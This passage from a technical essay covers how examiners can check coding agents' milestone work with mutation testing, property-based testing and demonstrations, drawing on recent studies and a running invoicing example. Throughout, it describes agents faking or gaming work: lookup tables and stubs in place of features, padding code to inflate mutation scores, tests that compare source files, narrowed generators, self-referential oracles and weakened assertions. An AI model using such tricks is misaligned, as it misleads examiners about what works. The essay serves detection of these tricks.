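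It helps to let the agent contest a rejection. That is how the fault in Sion and April's test runner was found. The runner called certain test functions without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the correct reference. In one run, the builder received these failures as counterexamples, explained what was wrong with the tests and left its code unchanged.

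## Mutation testing: checking whether the tests would notice a fault

A milestone often includes tests that the agent wrote. They are supposed to warn if a later change breaks the feature, and an examiner may also take them as evidence that the feature works now. The usual measure of these tests is coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. But a test can run a line without checking its result. For example, a test that computes an invoice total and checks only that it is a number covers the whole calculation, but would still pass if every total were wrong.

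In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a test suite that a language model wrote for one function from a collection of Java programming problems. The suite ran every line and branch of the function but detected only 4% of the small faults that a tool inserted. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) reports that one project's tests missed all 255 faults planted in one module because no test loaded that module.

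Both figures come from mutation testing, in which each small fault goes into its own copy of the program, called a mutant.

### How it works

The examiner first runs the suite on the unchanged program, where every test should pass. A tool then makes the mutants. Rule-based tools such as mutmut (for Python) and PITest (for Java) apply a fixed list of edits, such as replacing a plus with a minus or changing a number, with one edit per mutant. The examiner runs the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed that mutant. If all tests pass, the mutant has survived, and the examiner has found a specific change to the program that the tests don't detect.

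The mutation score is the share of killable mutants that the suite kills:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant changes the program's text but not its behavior, so no test can kill it. Suppose the invoicing program limits a discount to the value of the order with the line `if discount > subtotal: discount = subtotal`. Changing `>` to `>=` has no effect, because when the two amounts are equal the assignment changes nothing. No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5–20% of all mutants. Many published scores include them in the total and are therefore too low. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the suite kills 81, the correct score is 81 out of 90, or 90%, but a tool that counts all 100 will report 81%.

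Suppose the company adds a volume discount to the totals milestone: orders of 200.00 or more get 5% off. The agent writes this correctly:

```python
def volume_discount(subtotal):
    if subtotal >= 200:
        return subtotal * 0.05
    return 0
```

The table compares three suites. The vague suite calls the function with 300 and 50 and checks that each result is a number. The ordinary suite uses the same inputs but checks that the results are 15 and 0. The boundary suite adds a test that checks that an order of exactly 200 gets a discount of 10.

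| Mutant | Vague suite | Ordinary suite | Boundary suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | survives | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | survives | killed | killed |
| `200` becomes `201` | survives | survives | killed |
| `0.05` becomes `1.05` | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | survives | killed | killed |
| Mutation score | 0% | 60% | 100% |

All three suites have 100% coverage, but the ordinary suite would still pass if a later edit took the discount away from customers who spend exactly 200.00. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in tests that models wrote for a function that validates dates. The models tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, but rarely the first of the month, the only day for which changing `day < 1` to `day <= 1` affects the result.

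### How strong agents' own tests are

Agents do not necessarily write weaker tests than people do. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared test suites written by three coding agents with suites written by people.

| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90.5% | 75.2% | 13.8% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 64.7% | 13.7% |
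| Codex | 75.5% | 54.6% | 7.9% |
| People | 73.0% | 56.6% | 13.6% |

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of open-source projects, also found no clear gap between agents and people, contrary to expectation. It counted an assertion (the line in a test that states what must be true) as weak if it checked only that something existed, had a certain type or met a yes-or-no condition. About 15% of the agents' assertions were weak, a somewhat higher share than in human-written tests.

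Scores fall sharply when agents have less information. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests from specifications. On a sample of 30 projects, one model, Sol, reached a mutation score of 25.5% with the researchers' detailed specifications, but only 4.0% with the developers' own documentation instead. A score of 60% may therefore be poor for one milestone and excellent for another.

A single score also doesn't show where the gaps are. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. The tests covered over 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs on average, but only 39% of empty inputs, 35% of missing ones and 24% of negative ones. They were also bad at detecting changes to error handling. A test suite for the invoicing program could therefore score well overall without ever testing a negative refund.

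*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with the crudest mutation, replacing the tested code with code that does nothing (a no-op ablation). Agents' test suites passed this check about 10–15 percentage points more often than they met a checklist of behaviors the tests had to cover. Agents mostly tested what a function should do, and rarely what it should refuse or leave unchanged.

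### Writing tests against the survivors

Each surviving mutant points to a missing test. Otterson measured how well a model could use a list of survivors to write those tests, in an experiment whose design and analysis were public before it ran. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five initial test suites for each of four Python modules, and Otterson froze all 20. The same model, now acting as a critic, then received the surviving mutants with the exact edits and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. The critic could add tests but not change existing ones, and a new test counted only if it passed twice on the unmodified code. Otterson used the test runner, not a model, to determine which mutants were killed.

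The critic killed 78% of the survivors on average, with an interval of 59.2% to 93.5%. The result varied a lot by module. The critic killed 99% of the survivors on one module, but on another it killed five of ten in every run.

Freezing the first suites was necessary because they varied so much. On one module, the five first suites killed from 29 to 45 of 69 mutants. In an earlier experiment, Otterson let every condition start with its own new suite, which made it impossible to tell whether a good result came from the critic or from a strong first suite.

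The model calls were cheap. The Claude critic cost $11.14 for 457 additional kills, or about 2.4 cents each. Starting from the same frozen suites, a critic from another provider, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, made 523 for $2.01, or 0.4 cents each. It cost less mostly because it wrote far less text. It also killed a larger share of the survivors, but a single run accounts for 59% of the difference in kills. In that run, the test program rejected one of Claude's replies for its format and the next because it hit the length limit.

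The length limit had already caused a false result. The first analysis of the earlier experiment found 217 mutants that only the OpenAI critic had killed and none that only Claude had killed, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10<sup>−66</sup>. But the test program had been cutting off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens without recording it. The truncated test files were invalid, so those rounds scored zero kills. A review of the finished analysis found the problem. After the correction, the difference was five mutants, too few to support a conclusion. Part of the drop came from losing one module, which Otterson could not rerun successfully. A checkpoint that uses such a loop should record a truncated reply as a failed measurement, because a critic that tried and found nothing would also score zero.

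The 78% warrants some caution because it comes from four modules in one language, two of them from Otterson's own projects. Nobody removed equivalent mutants, so the true rate is probably higher. More importantly, the experiment's only comparison was with doing nothing further, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from seeing the survivors and how much would have come from just asking for more tests.

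### Treating a submitted change as a possible mutant

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta uses to direct test writing in a large existing codebase with mutants. ACH takes a written concern, such as a past privacy bug, and has a model introduce similar faults into the code. It keeps the faults that the existing tests miss and has the model write tests that catch them. From 10,795 classes (units of code), ACH produced 571 new tests. Nearly half of them, 277, covered no new lines, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed for usefulness.

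When a model writes the mutants, many can be equivalent to the original code. The researchers inspected 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model had added a comment announcing a bug but changed no code that runs, which is a small example of faked work. A second model asked to spot equivalent mutants found only 47% of them. Once the system stripped out added comments and discarded identical copies, it found 96%.

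*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to code changes as engineers submit them. The simpler version treats the changed code as a mutant of the old code and looks for a test that passes on the old code but fails on the new. Such a test shows that behavior has changed, but not whether anyone intended the change. In the more elaborate version, a model infers the purpose of the change, lists what could go wrong, and builds a mutant of the old code for each risk. Tests that kill those mutants then run on the new code.

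The team analyzed 22,126 tests from these two methods and several baselines. Of the tests from the simpler method, 2.5% passed on the old version and failed on the new one. The share was 6.4% for the method that inferred the purpose, and at most 2% for tests written without knowledge of the change.

Most of these failures were false alarms, so rules, model judges and human reviewers filtered them first. Over about six weeks, the team messaged 41 engineers about suspicious changes. Eight of the changes were real faults, and four of those would have led to serious failures in production. The team described each change in behavior and asked whether the engineer expected it, so dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

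This suits the later milestones of a long task, where an agent edits code already accepted at earlier checkpoints. Suppose the agent breaks the discount calculation while working on refunds. The examiner would receive a question like "Order 1003 used to come to 108.00 and now comes to 120.00. Is that intended?" and could answer it without reading any code.

This method does not help with an entirely new feature. The previous version had no refund function, so no refund test can pass there. One of Meta's filters would also hide deferred work, because it discards failures caused by a "not implemented" error on the assumption that the engineer put the error there deliberately. At an agent's checkpoint, the examiner needs to see any such error in a milestone reported as complete.

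### Mutants written to slip past a known suite

Rule-based tools produce many mutants that almost any test would kill. Kiele and colleagues instead gave a model a short Python problem, its correct solution and its tests, and asked it to add a subtle bug that those tests would all miss. They then ran a much larger hidden suite to check that the bug was real. The table shows the share of mutants that passed the tests the model was given but failed the larger suite, on two collections of problems. The first two rows are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models.

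| Source of the mutants | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Same model without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The difference between the model and mutmut is smaller than it appears. On HumanEval, the model produced 144 confirmed faults from one mutant per problem, while mutmut produced 126 from about 17 per problem. The model's main benefit is that it leaves far fewer useless mutants to run and sort through.

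The larger suite missed another 65 of Gemini's mutants, which one of the researchers checked by hand. Only nine were equivalent to the original program, while 49 were real faults. The other seven depended on details that the problem statement did not specify.

The known suites were small, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem in one collection and three in the other, and the functions were short. A thorough suite for a large program would be harder to evade. An examiner also has no larger suite to confirm that the mutants are faulty, so a person has to decide whether each surviving mutant breaks a requirement. Still, an examiner could use the method to check an agent's tests with a few targeted faults. The results also show that a few visible tests do little to constrain a capable model, since the model could, when asked, write a wrong program that passed them.

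In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had one agent write mutants that the current tests missed and another write tests to kill them, over several rounds. On Java projects with known historical bugs, the resulting tests improved the detection rate by 8.6% over the best earlier method based on language models. The gain is modest, but it was measured on real bugs, while most of the other results here are for artificial ones only.

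### What a perfect score can hide

Mutation testing checks the tests against the code, so a milestone can score well even if neither matches the requirements. The refund stub from the invoicing program is one line, `return "success"`. If a tool changes "success" to another word, the visible test fails because it expects "success", and the milestone gets a mutation score of 100% without containing any refund code. Missing functionality has no lines to mutate, so it cannot lower the score.

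The lookup table does nearly as well. If the tool alters one of the three stored totals, a visible test fails. A change to the default of 0.00 survives, but the agent can fix that by adding a test asserting that unknown orders cost nothing. In such cases, the number of mutants can be more informative than the score. An examiner who expects a payment feature and sees that the tool found only one thing to change should open the file.

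A strong suite can also enforce a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads "200.00 or more" as "more than 200.00". It writes `subtotal > 200` and a boundary test that expects no discount at exactly 200.00. When the tool changes `>` to `>=`, the program becomes correct, but the boundary test kills this mutant. The score is 100%, and anyone who later corrects the rule will see that test fail.

Automatic test writing can make this worse. Chang and colleagues treat the current program as free of bugs while the two agents work. Otterson's procedure drops every new test that fails on the unmodified code, which removes mistaken tests but also removes correct tests that expose a fault in that code. An examiner should therefore keep the dropped tests and compare them with the requirements, because some may have found a fault in the milestone.

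Mutation testing is more reliable when used to score tests that someone else wrote from the requirements. Sion and April did something similar when they compared the builder's tests with the verifier's on 46 faulty programs. Once the invoicing program passes the held-out tests, a company can make mutants of the program and see which ones those tests miss. If the boundary mutant of the volume discount survives, the company needs to add another order to the held-out tests, regardless of the agent's own tests.

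### Setting a threshold

None of these experiments tested a pass mark for accepting milestones. Requiring 100% would be a mistake, because with 5–20% equivalent mutants, even a perfect suite would score only 80–95% until someone identified and excluded them. A company can instead run the same tool with the same settings on a few milestones that someone has already examined closely, and set the mark slightly below the scores of the good ones. It should count only mutants in code that the milestone added or changed. Otherwise, a large amount of well-tested older code can hide untested new code.

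A percentage threshold is too lenient for code that handles money, since a single surviving mutant may be the one that matters. Each survivor in that code should lead to a new test or to a written explanation, checked by the examiner, of why the mutant is equivalent. A looser standard is enough for something like the layout of the accountant's export. A score near zero is good evidence that the tests check very little, and the milestone should be sent back. Mutation scores do not show whether the feature itself is missing or working.

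An agent that knows the pass mark can reach it without improving its tests. The easiest way is to add code whose mutants are easy to kill. If 20 of 100 mutants survive, the score is 80%; adding trivial code with 100 more mutants, all of them killed, raises it to 90% while the same 20 still survive. An agent can also record whatever the program currently returns and write tests that assert those values, which kills many mutants but preserves every existing mistake. Or it can claim that surviving mutants are equivalent to the original program.

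The most extreme trick is a test that compares the program's source file with a stored copy, which kills every mutant without checking any behavior. Otterson notes a related gap in his own setup, where a test could in principle have failed because it recognized the mutation tool from file paths or timing. A simple control is to include a few copies of the program in which only a comment has changed. Tests of behavior will pass on these copies, so a suite that fails on them is reacting to something other than behavior.

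Crashes can inflate the score too. When a mutant crashes the program, the test fails even if it contains no useful assertion. Shi and colleagues gave no credit for such kills when they measured how well assertions check results, and a checkpoint can apply the same rule.

As with held-out tests, the examiner should run the tool on a machine that the agent cannot reach and make new mutants for each submission. The agent needs to see some surviving mutants to know which tests to write, so the examiner can show it half of them and score the revised suite on the other half. An agent that has understood the boundary problem should kill some of the hidden mutants, while one that only wrote a test for each survivor it was shown may not.

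## Property-based testing: checking rules on generated inputs

A held-out suite is a fixed list of inputs and answers, so it becomes less useful as the agent learns what is on it. In property-based testing, the examiner instead writes a property, a rule that must hold for every valid input, and software generates new inputs on each run to check it.

*Teralizer* (2025), which describes a tool for turning ordinary tests into property-based ones, illustrates the difference with an absolute-value function. If a fault makes the function return −5 for 5, an ordinary test that abs(0) equals 0 still passes, but a property-based test that the result is never negative fails on the first positive number generated.

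Besides the property, a property-based test needs a generator, which draws random valid inputs, and an oracle, which checks whether the program's output for each input obeys the property. Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for these tests, tries 100 inputs per test by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller one that also fails, a step called shrinking.

### An invoice followed by a full refund

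In the invoicing program, an invoice followed by a full refund should leave a balance of zero, where the balance is the invoice total minus all refunds. The examiner could test this rule as follows:

```python
@given(order=random_orders())
def test_full_refund_clears_the_balance(order):
    due = amount_due(order)      # the examiner's own calculation
    invoice = create_invoice(order)
    assert balance(invoice) == due
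    refund(invoice.id, due)
    assert balance(invoice) == 0
```

The generator, `random_orders`, generates an order number, one to ten line items and sometimes a discount. The examiner writes `amount_due` from the requirements, in a few lines of code that add up the order, subtract the discount and add the tax.

Suppose the first random order has six lines and a 15% discount. The agent's lookup table returns a total of 0.00, so the first check fails. Hypothesis then removes lines and lowers the numbers as long as the test keeps failing. It might end with a case that a person can understand at a glance, in which the order is a single item at 1.00 with no discount and the program charges nothing instead of 1.20.

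The next table shows why the test needs both checks. The order is one item at 10.00, so the amount due is 12.00.

| Program | Balance after invoicing | Balance after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.00 | 0.00 |
| Lookup table, working refund | 0.00 | −12.00, or the refund fails |
| Correct totals, refund stub | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Lookup table, refund stub | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is what the agent submitted. Its two faults cancel out because the customer already owes nothing before the refund, and the refund doesn't change the balance. The submission would therefore pass a test that checks only the final balance.

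The lookup table fails the first check because it holds answers for only three orders, and the generator makes up different orders every time. The table of stored outputs that Zhao and colleagues found in place of a C compiler would also fail, because an agent cannot store the output of test programs that do not exist yet.

The examiner can even tell the agent the rule in advance, because an agent that implements the formula for the amount due has done the work. But the agent should not have access to the examiner's code, or its program could call `amount_due` instead of implementing the formula.

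A test can also generate a sequence of operations and check the rules after every step. For the invoicing program, it might mix new invoices, partial refunds and exports, and keep its own record of what each customer owes. A refund function that compares each refund with the original total instead of the remaining balance would pass the test above but fail on a full refund followed by a refund of 0.01.

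*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in a photo-sharing application built by an agent. The requirements stated that following a public account takes effect immediately. The test set up two accounts in each of six prior relationships, then had one follow the other. This worked in five cases. In the sixth, the first user had asked to follow the second while the second account was private. After that account became public, the first user tried again to follow it, but the request stayed "pending" and the account's posts never appeared. Someone testing the feature by hand would probably have used two new accounts and seen it work.

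### How many inputs it takes

If a fault affects a share p of the inputs that the generator draws, the chance that at least one of n independent inputs hits it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of inputs affected | Chance with 100 inputs | Chance with 1,000 inputs | Inputs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
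| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | about 300,000 |

For the lookup table, p is close to 100%, so the first input usually exposes it. Work that handles only common cases is harder to catch. If the agent left out discounts and a fifth of the generated orders include a discount, 100 inputs will almost certainly reveal the gap. If the generator never produces a discount, p is zero and no number of inputs will reveal it.

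Generated inputs are usually weakest at boundaries. Suppose the agent writes `subtotal > 200` where the volume discount requires `>=`. A generator that draws subtotals evenly between 0.01 and 1,000.00 produces exactly 200.00 once in 100,000 orders, as the bottom row of the table shows. The examiner can fix this by having the generator choose 200.00 in one order out of ten. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which one generator happened to cover a boundary. It drew altitudes in whole thousands of feet, so it produced exactly 14,000 feet, where a speed limit changes. This helped a property-based test kill a mutant that the hand-written tests had missed.

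*Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, scores them by whether they find planted faults. An examiner can do this on a small scale at a checkpoint by planting the boundary fault and checking whether the generator finds it.

Running far more inputs is rarely worth it. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. Of the mutants that property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs and, according to Canedo, quoting the study, 96% within 350. If a fault survives that many inputs, a better generator or a stricter rule will probably help more than another thousand inputs.

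In the same projects, the average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks a small piece of code on fixed examples. Unit tests still found more mutants in total. Of the 1,610 that the tests detected, unit tests found 1,365 and property-based tests found 467, including 245 that the unit tests missed. The factor of 50 therefore describes the value of writing one more test, and the two kinds work best together.

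Ravi and Coblenz also found that tests for exceptions, types and membership in a collection were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. I don't expect that ranking to hold for faked work. The lookup table never crashes and always returns a number, so it would pass a test for exceptions or types.

A much smaller experiment also supports using both kinds of test. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had a model write both for 16 short programs with known faults. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13.

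### Properties from the code or from the requirements

Finding good rules used to be the hard part of property-based testing, but models have made it much easier. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages and test the properties it found. The agent looked for patterns such as round trips (decoding an encoded value returns the original) and operations that undo each other, like the refund.

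The agent produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. The researchers judged 56% of a sample of 50 to be valid bugs, so they estimated a cost of about $10 per valid bug. They had drawn the sample from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest, so the real cost may be somewhat higher. In one bug, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The agent caught this by checking that the chunks together made up the original dictionary.

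The agent was instructed to test only properties explicitly claimed in the code. This is sensible for a mature package, whose documentation records what its developers intended. But when an agent has just written the program, any misunderstanding in the code will also be in the comments.

Shukla and colleagues compared this approach with one that starts from the requirements. They tested both on 25 applications, including imitations of GitHub, Discord and Uber, that coding agents had built from written product requirements. In the specification-first method, an agent wrote down rules from the requirements before it could look at the code, then used the code to find inputs that might break those rules. In the code-first method, adapted from the agent of Maaz and colleagues, the agent had only the code. Both methods used Claude Opus 5.

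The specification-first agents wrote 566 tests and found 126 candidate bugs. The code-first agents wrote 1,384 tests and found 113. Both methods found 70 of the bugs. The rest differed in kind:

| Kind of bug | Found only specification-first | Found only code-first |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input that the program fails to handle | 9 | 21 |
| Wrong results or broken rules | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong or outdated stored state | 19 | 5 |
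| Overlapping or half-finished operations | 7 | 4 |
| Access, identity and unsafe content | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 56 | 43 |

The stuck follow request is typical of the bugs found by testing from the requirements. Another was that an imitation of GitHub accepted two simultaneous changes, reported both as saved and kept only one. The code-first agent had tested simultaneous operations only where the code documented a guarantee, and the function that saved changes documented none. The code-first agents were better at finding crashes on malformed input, such as an invalid quantity in a shopping cart, because they could see in the code which functions checked their input.

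The difference between 126 and 113 is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The applications came without a list of their bugs, so another instance of Claude Opus 5 decided which failing tests revealed real bugs and which were duplicates. People checked 25 candidate bugs and judged them all genuine, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice. This suggests that the counted bugs are real, but it doesn't show how many bugs both methods missed.

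The experiment also does not show that requirements alone are the better source, because the specification-first agents could add rules after reading the code. In a stricter comparison, one group of agents had to take all its rules from the requirements and the other had to take them all from the code. The requirements group found 78 candidate bugs with 704 tests, and the code group found 117 with 502. Only 37 bugs were common to both. The code group therefore found more bugs per test, reversing the earlier result, but the two groups still found different kinds of bug.

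For detecting deferred work, I think the kind of property matters more than the number. If an agent never wrote the refund code, an examiner can't derive a refund property from the program but can still derive one from the requirements. An examiner with time for only a few properties should therefore take them from the requirements.

The requirements also show which part of a program is wrong when two parts disagree. In the imitation of Discord, a member could remove another member of equal rank, as the requirements allowed, but the program's interface marked the removal as forbidden. Both methods found the conflict, but the code-first agent proposed changing the correct removal function to match the incorrect interface, and its test would then have passed.

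### Results on large, established programs

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran Maaz and colleagues' agent on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They filed 180 bug reports. The programs' maintainers confirmed 109, of which 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. The maintainers rejected three, and the other 68 were still pending.

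Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a rule for what the result should be. One was in the database ArangoDB, where replacing text in an empty string returned nothing instead of an empty string. Faked work looks much more like these bugs than like a crash, since the agent has usually made sure the program runs.

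The documentation stated the property for 78% of the tests, according to a model's labels on a sample of 500. But these programs have long, careful manuals, and a company that gives its agent two paragraphs of requirements will get fewer usable rules from them. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* points out that writing the rules forces hidden assumptions into the open, so, as with held-out tests, it may at least reveal what the requirements leave out.

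### Rules that are wrong

In that study, people read and reproduced every candidate before filing a report, so the low rejection rate does not mean that a failing property is nearly always right. When Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 of the agent's 627 distinct raw failures from another part of the study, only nine were real bugs. The rest included tests that expected something the documentation never promised.

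In a study by Maaz and colleagues, an agent tested whether a function for calculating Easter always returned a Sunday. The function failed the test for some years in the Julian calendar, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendars differ. In another case, the agent tested whether an object called LookupDict behaved like a Python dictionary, as its name suggests. Its maintainer had explained years earlier that it was not meant to.

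Wrong rules are just as easy to write for invoices. One plausible but wrong rule is that splitting an order in two should not change what the customer pays overall. An order for 250.00 earns the 5% volume discount and comes to 285.00 with tax, while two orders for 125.00 come to 300.00 together. An agent could satisfy the rule only by breaking the volume discount. The examiner should therefore find the requirement that the shrunk counterexample violates before sending the milestone back. If there is no such requirement, the property is wrong or the requirements have a gap.

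### Rules that empty code obeys

A weak property is more dangerous at a checkpoint than a wrong one because it lets faulty code pass unnoticed. For example, it is correct that an order's total is never negative and that a discount never increases it, but a function that returns 0.00 for every order satisfies both rules. It also satisfies the stricter rule that doubling every quantity in a small order doubles the total, since twice zero is zero.

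Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function. If the only rule is that the output must be in order, a function that loses half the elements passes, and so does one that always returns an empty list. The test must also check that the output has the same elements as the input.

Canedo encountered this problem with a simulated aircraft that was instructed to circle a point but flew a perfectly shaped loop 8.5 nautical miles away from it. The property-based tests all passed because they checked the order in which the aircraft flew the parts of the loop, but not its position. His policy is therefore that rules about what must not happen are not enough, and each test suite also needs at least one rule of another kind, such as one about what must happen. For totals, the examiner could require that adding one item at 10.00 to a small order without a discount raises the total by exactly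 12.00, a test that code always returning zero would fail.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own code over many steps, includes a task to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. A Lua program can check its own results with `assert`, which stops the program when a check fails. An interpreter in which `assert` never fails would therefore run every such program to the end, even when its results are wrong. The benchmark guards against this related trick by including programs that must stop with an error, which the fake interpreter fails to do.

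Replacing the feature with code that does nothing (a no-op ablation) exposes weak properties with little effort. Properties that still pass may be worth keeping for other reasons, but they are not evidence that the feature exists. *AuraForge* (2026), which describes a way to generate security tests for training coding agents, similarly requires the tests to fail on the vulnerable version of a program and pass on the repaired one. If an agent cannot write such tests, the researchers drop the task.

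Some faked work obeys even a strong rule because the missing part is outside what the test checks. A refund function could subtract the right amount from the stored balance but never contact the payment provider. The refund test would pass on every input, though no customer got any money back. Naziri and colleagues call this problem low observability and found it worst in tests of whole systems, which check only what the program prints. For refunds, the examiner has to look outside the program, such as at the transaction list of the payment provider's test account.

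### Properties the agent writes for itself

An agent that writes properties for its own milestone controls all three parts of the test and can make any of them too easy. A list of rules with "100 inputs passed" next to each can still look convincing.

The least visible way is to take the expected value from the code under test. If the agent replaces the examiner's `amount_due` with its own `compute_total`, the first check in the refund test compares the lookup table with itself. Both sides are zero, and the test passes on every order. Canedo measured how much such tests reduce fault detection. In his simulator, the width of an aircraft's holding loop must be within 6% of the expected value. A planted fault made the aircraft fly too slowly, which shrank the loop by 24%, but the test passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When he calculated the expected width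 from published speed limits instead, the tests killed eight more of 46 mutants, including the one at 14,000 feet, with no change to the simulator.

Before that repair, property-based tests had killed only three of the 366 mutants that the hand-written tests missed. Self-comparison explains only part of this result. On the holding module, the largest group of surviving mutants was in two functions that the property-based tests never called. Canedo studied one system and was its only developer, working with a coding agent that wrote both the code and the tests. The numbers are therefore hard to generalize, though the setup resembles that of an agent testing its own milestone.

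The agent can also narrow the generator, deliberately or not, until the failures disappear. In one session that Naziri and colleagues describe, the agent found and reported a bug in a PyTorch function, but the final version of its test no longer generated the inputs that triggered the bug, so anyone who ran only that version would have seen it pass.

Discarding inputs has the same effect. Some of the database tests in that study skip every query that the server rejects, so they cannot detect a server that rejects valid queries. An invoicing program that refused all discounted orders would pass such a test. An agent can also loosen the comparison, for example by accepting any total within 50.00 of the right one. *The Verification Horizon* lists weakened assertions among the shortcuts that coding agents take.

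The examiner can catch much of this without reading the program. The test run should report how many inputs the test discarded and how many had a discount, a refund or an amount at a boundary. Each run on the examiner's machine should use a new random seed (the number that determines which inputs the generator draws), and the examiner should keep the seed to reproduce any failure.

Testing the properties themselves also helps. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) does this with "property mutants", versions of a function that a model writes to violate one specific property. For the refund rule, a mutant might refund only half the amount. If the agent's refund test passes on this mutant, the test does not check the rule it is named after.

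It is safer to keep the agent away from the rules altogether. In *AuraForge*, one agent writes the security property from public records without access to the code, and a second turns it into tests. At a checkpoint, the examiner or a separate model can write the rules in plain language from the requirements and have another model turn them into code. Shukla and colleagues keep a plain-language list of rules alongside the tests. A person can compare a page of rules with the requirements in a few minutes, and can spot a missing refund rule much more easily than missing refund code.

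## Demonstrations of working functionality

In a demonstration, the examiner uses the delivered program to do a task that its users need, or watches someone else do so. For the invoicing program, the examiner might import an order, read the total, refund part of it and open the accountant's file. Demonstrations need no test code, and people who cannot program can follow them.

Accepting a milestone because a demonstration went well relies on three premises:

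1. The behavior shown is the behavior that users need.
2. The component that the agent delivered produced that behavior.
3. The same thing would happen again with other inputs.

Nikola's electric truck shows how a demonstration can look good when the last two are false. In December 2016, the American company presented a prototype, the Nikola One. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of its founder, Trevor Milton, the truck had no gears or motors, and a power cord running under it to the wall kept its lights and screens on. The next year, another company wanted to film the truck stopping at a stop sign for a commercial. The truck could not drive, so people towed it to the top of a hill three times, and each time the driver released the brakes and let it roll down. In January 2018, Nikola posted a video made from the footage, in which the truck seems to be driving along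 a level road.

Milton went to trial for misleading investors about this truck and other products, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*). President Trump pardoned him in March 2025 (Axios, *Trump pardons Nikola founder Trevor Milton*, 2025).

Nikola's video showed the real truck moving, but it was rolling downhill and would have stood still on a flat road. Anyone who could choose the road would have found this out immediately. An agent that prepares its own demonstration controls what the examiner sees, as Nikola did with its video.

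### Whether the behavior is what users need

*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated website with a form that accepts an entry and shows a success notice, although the site has no database to store the entry. A tester who watches only the screen would count this as working. The paper's benchmark therefore also checks the database log after each action on the screen, and gives credit only if the log shows the matching change.

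Visible controls may also do nothing. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 coding-agent systems build applications from design drawings, then operated the controls automatically. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower for making controls work than for putting them in the right place. In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. That figure probably overstates the problem. The automatic verdicts agreed with human inspection in only 88% of cases, and the designs average about 325 marked controls each (not all of them scored), so a sound application could easily have one control wrongly flagged.

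Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, combine tests of the code with demonstrations to a model and to people. Their benchmark has 108 tasks, each of which asks an agent to build a browser game from a written specification, some reference images and an empty folder. The median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the agent. The researchers evaluate each game in three ways:

- **Functional tests:** Before seeing any game, a model splits the requirements into small items that stay fixed. Once a game exists, other models write tests of those items to fit its code. The expected values come from the specification, and the tests never look at the screen.
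- **Agent playtesting:** A model reads only the specification and lists the situations that a player should meet. A second model plays the game and records a short clip of each situation, and a third judges how the game looks and how well it responds.
- **Human comparison:** A participant plays two games built by different agents for the same task, without knowing which agent built which, and votes for the better one.

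All the scores in the table are out of 100. The last column is an agent's expected win rate against an average opponent.

| Agent | Functional tests | Playability | 3D presentation | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
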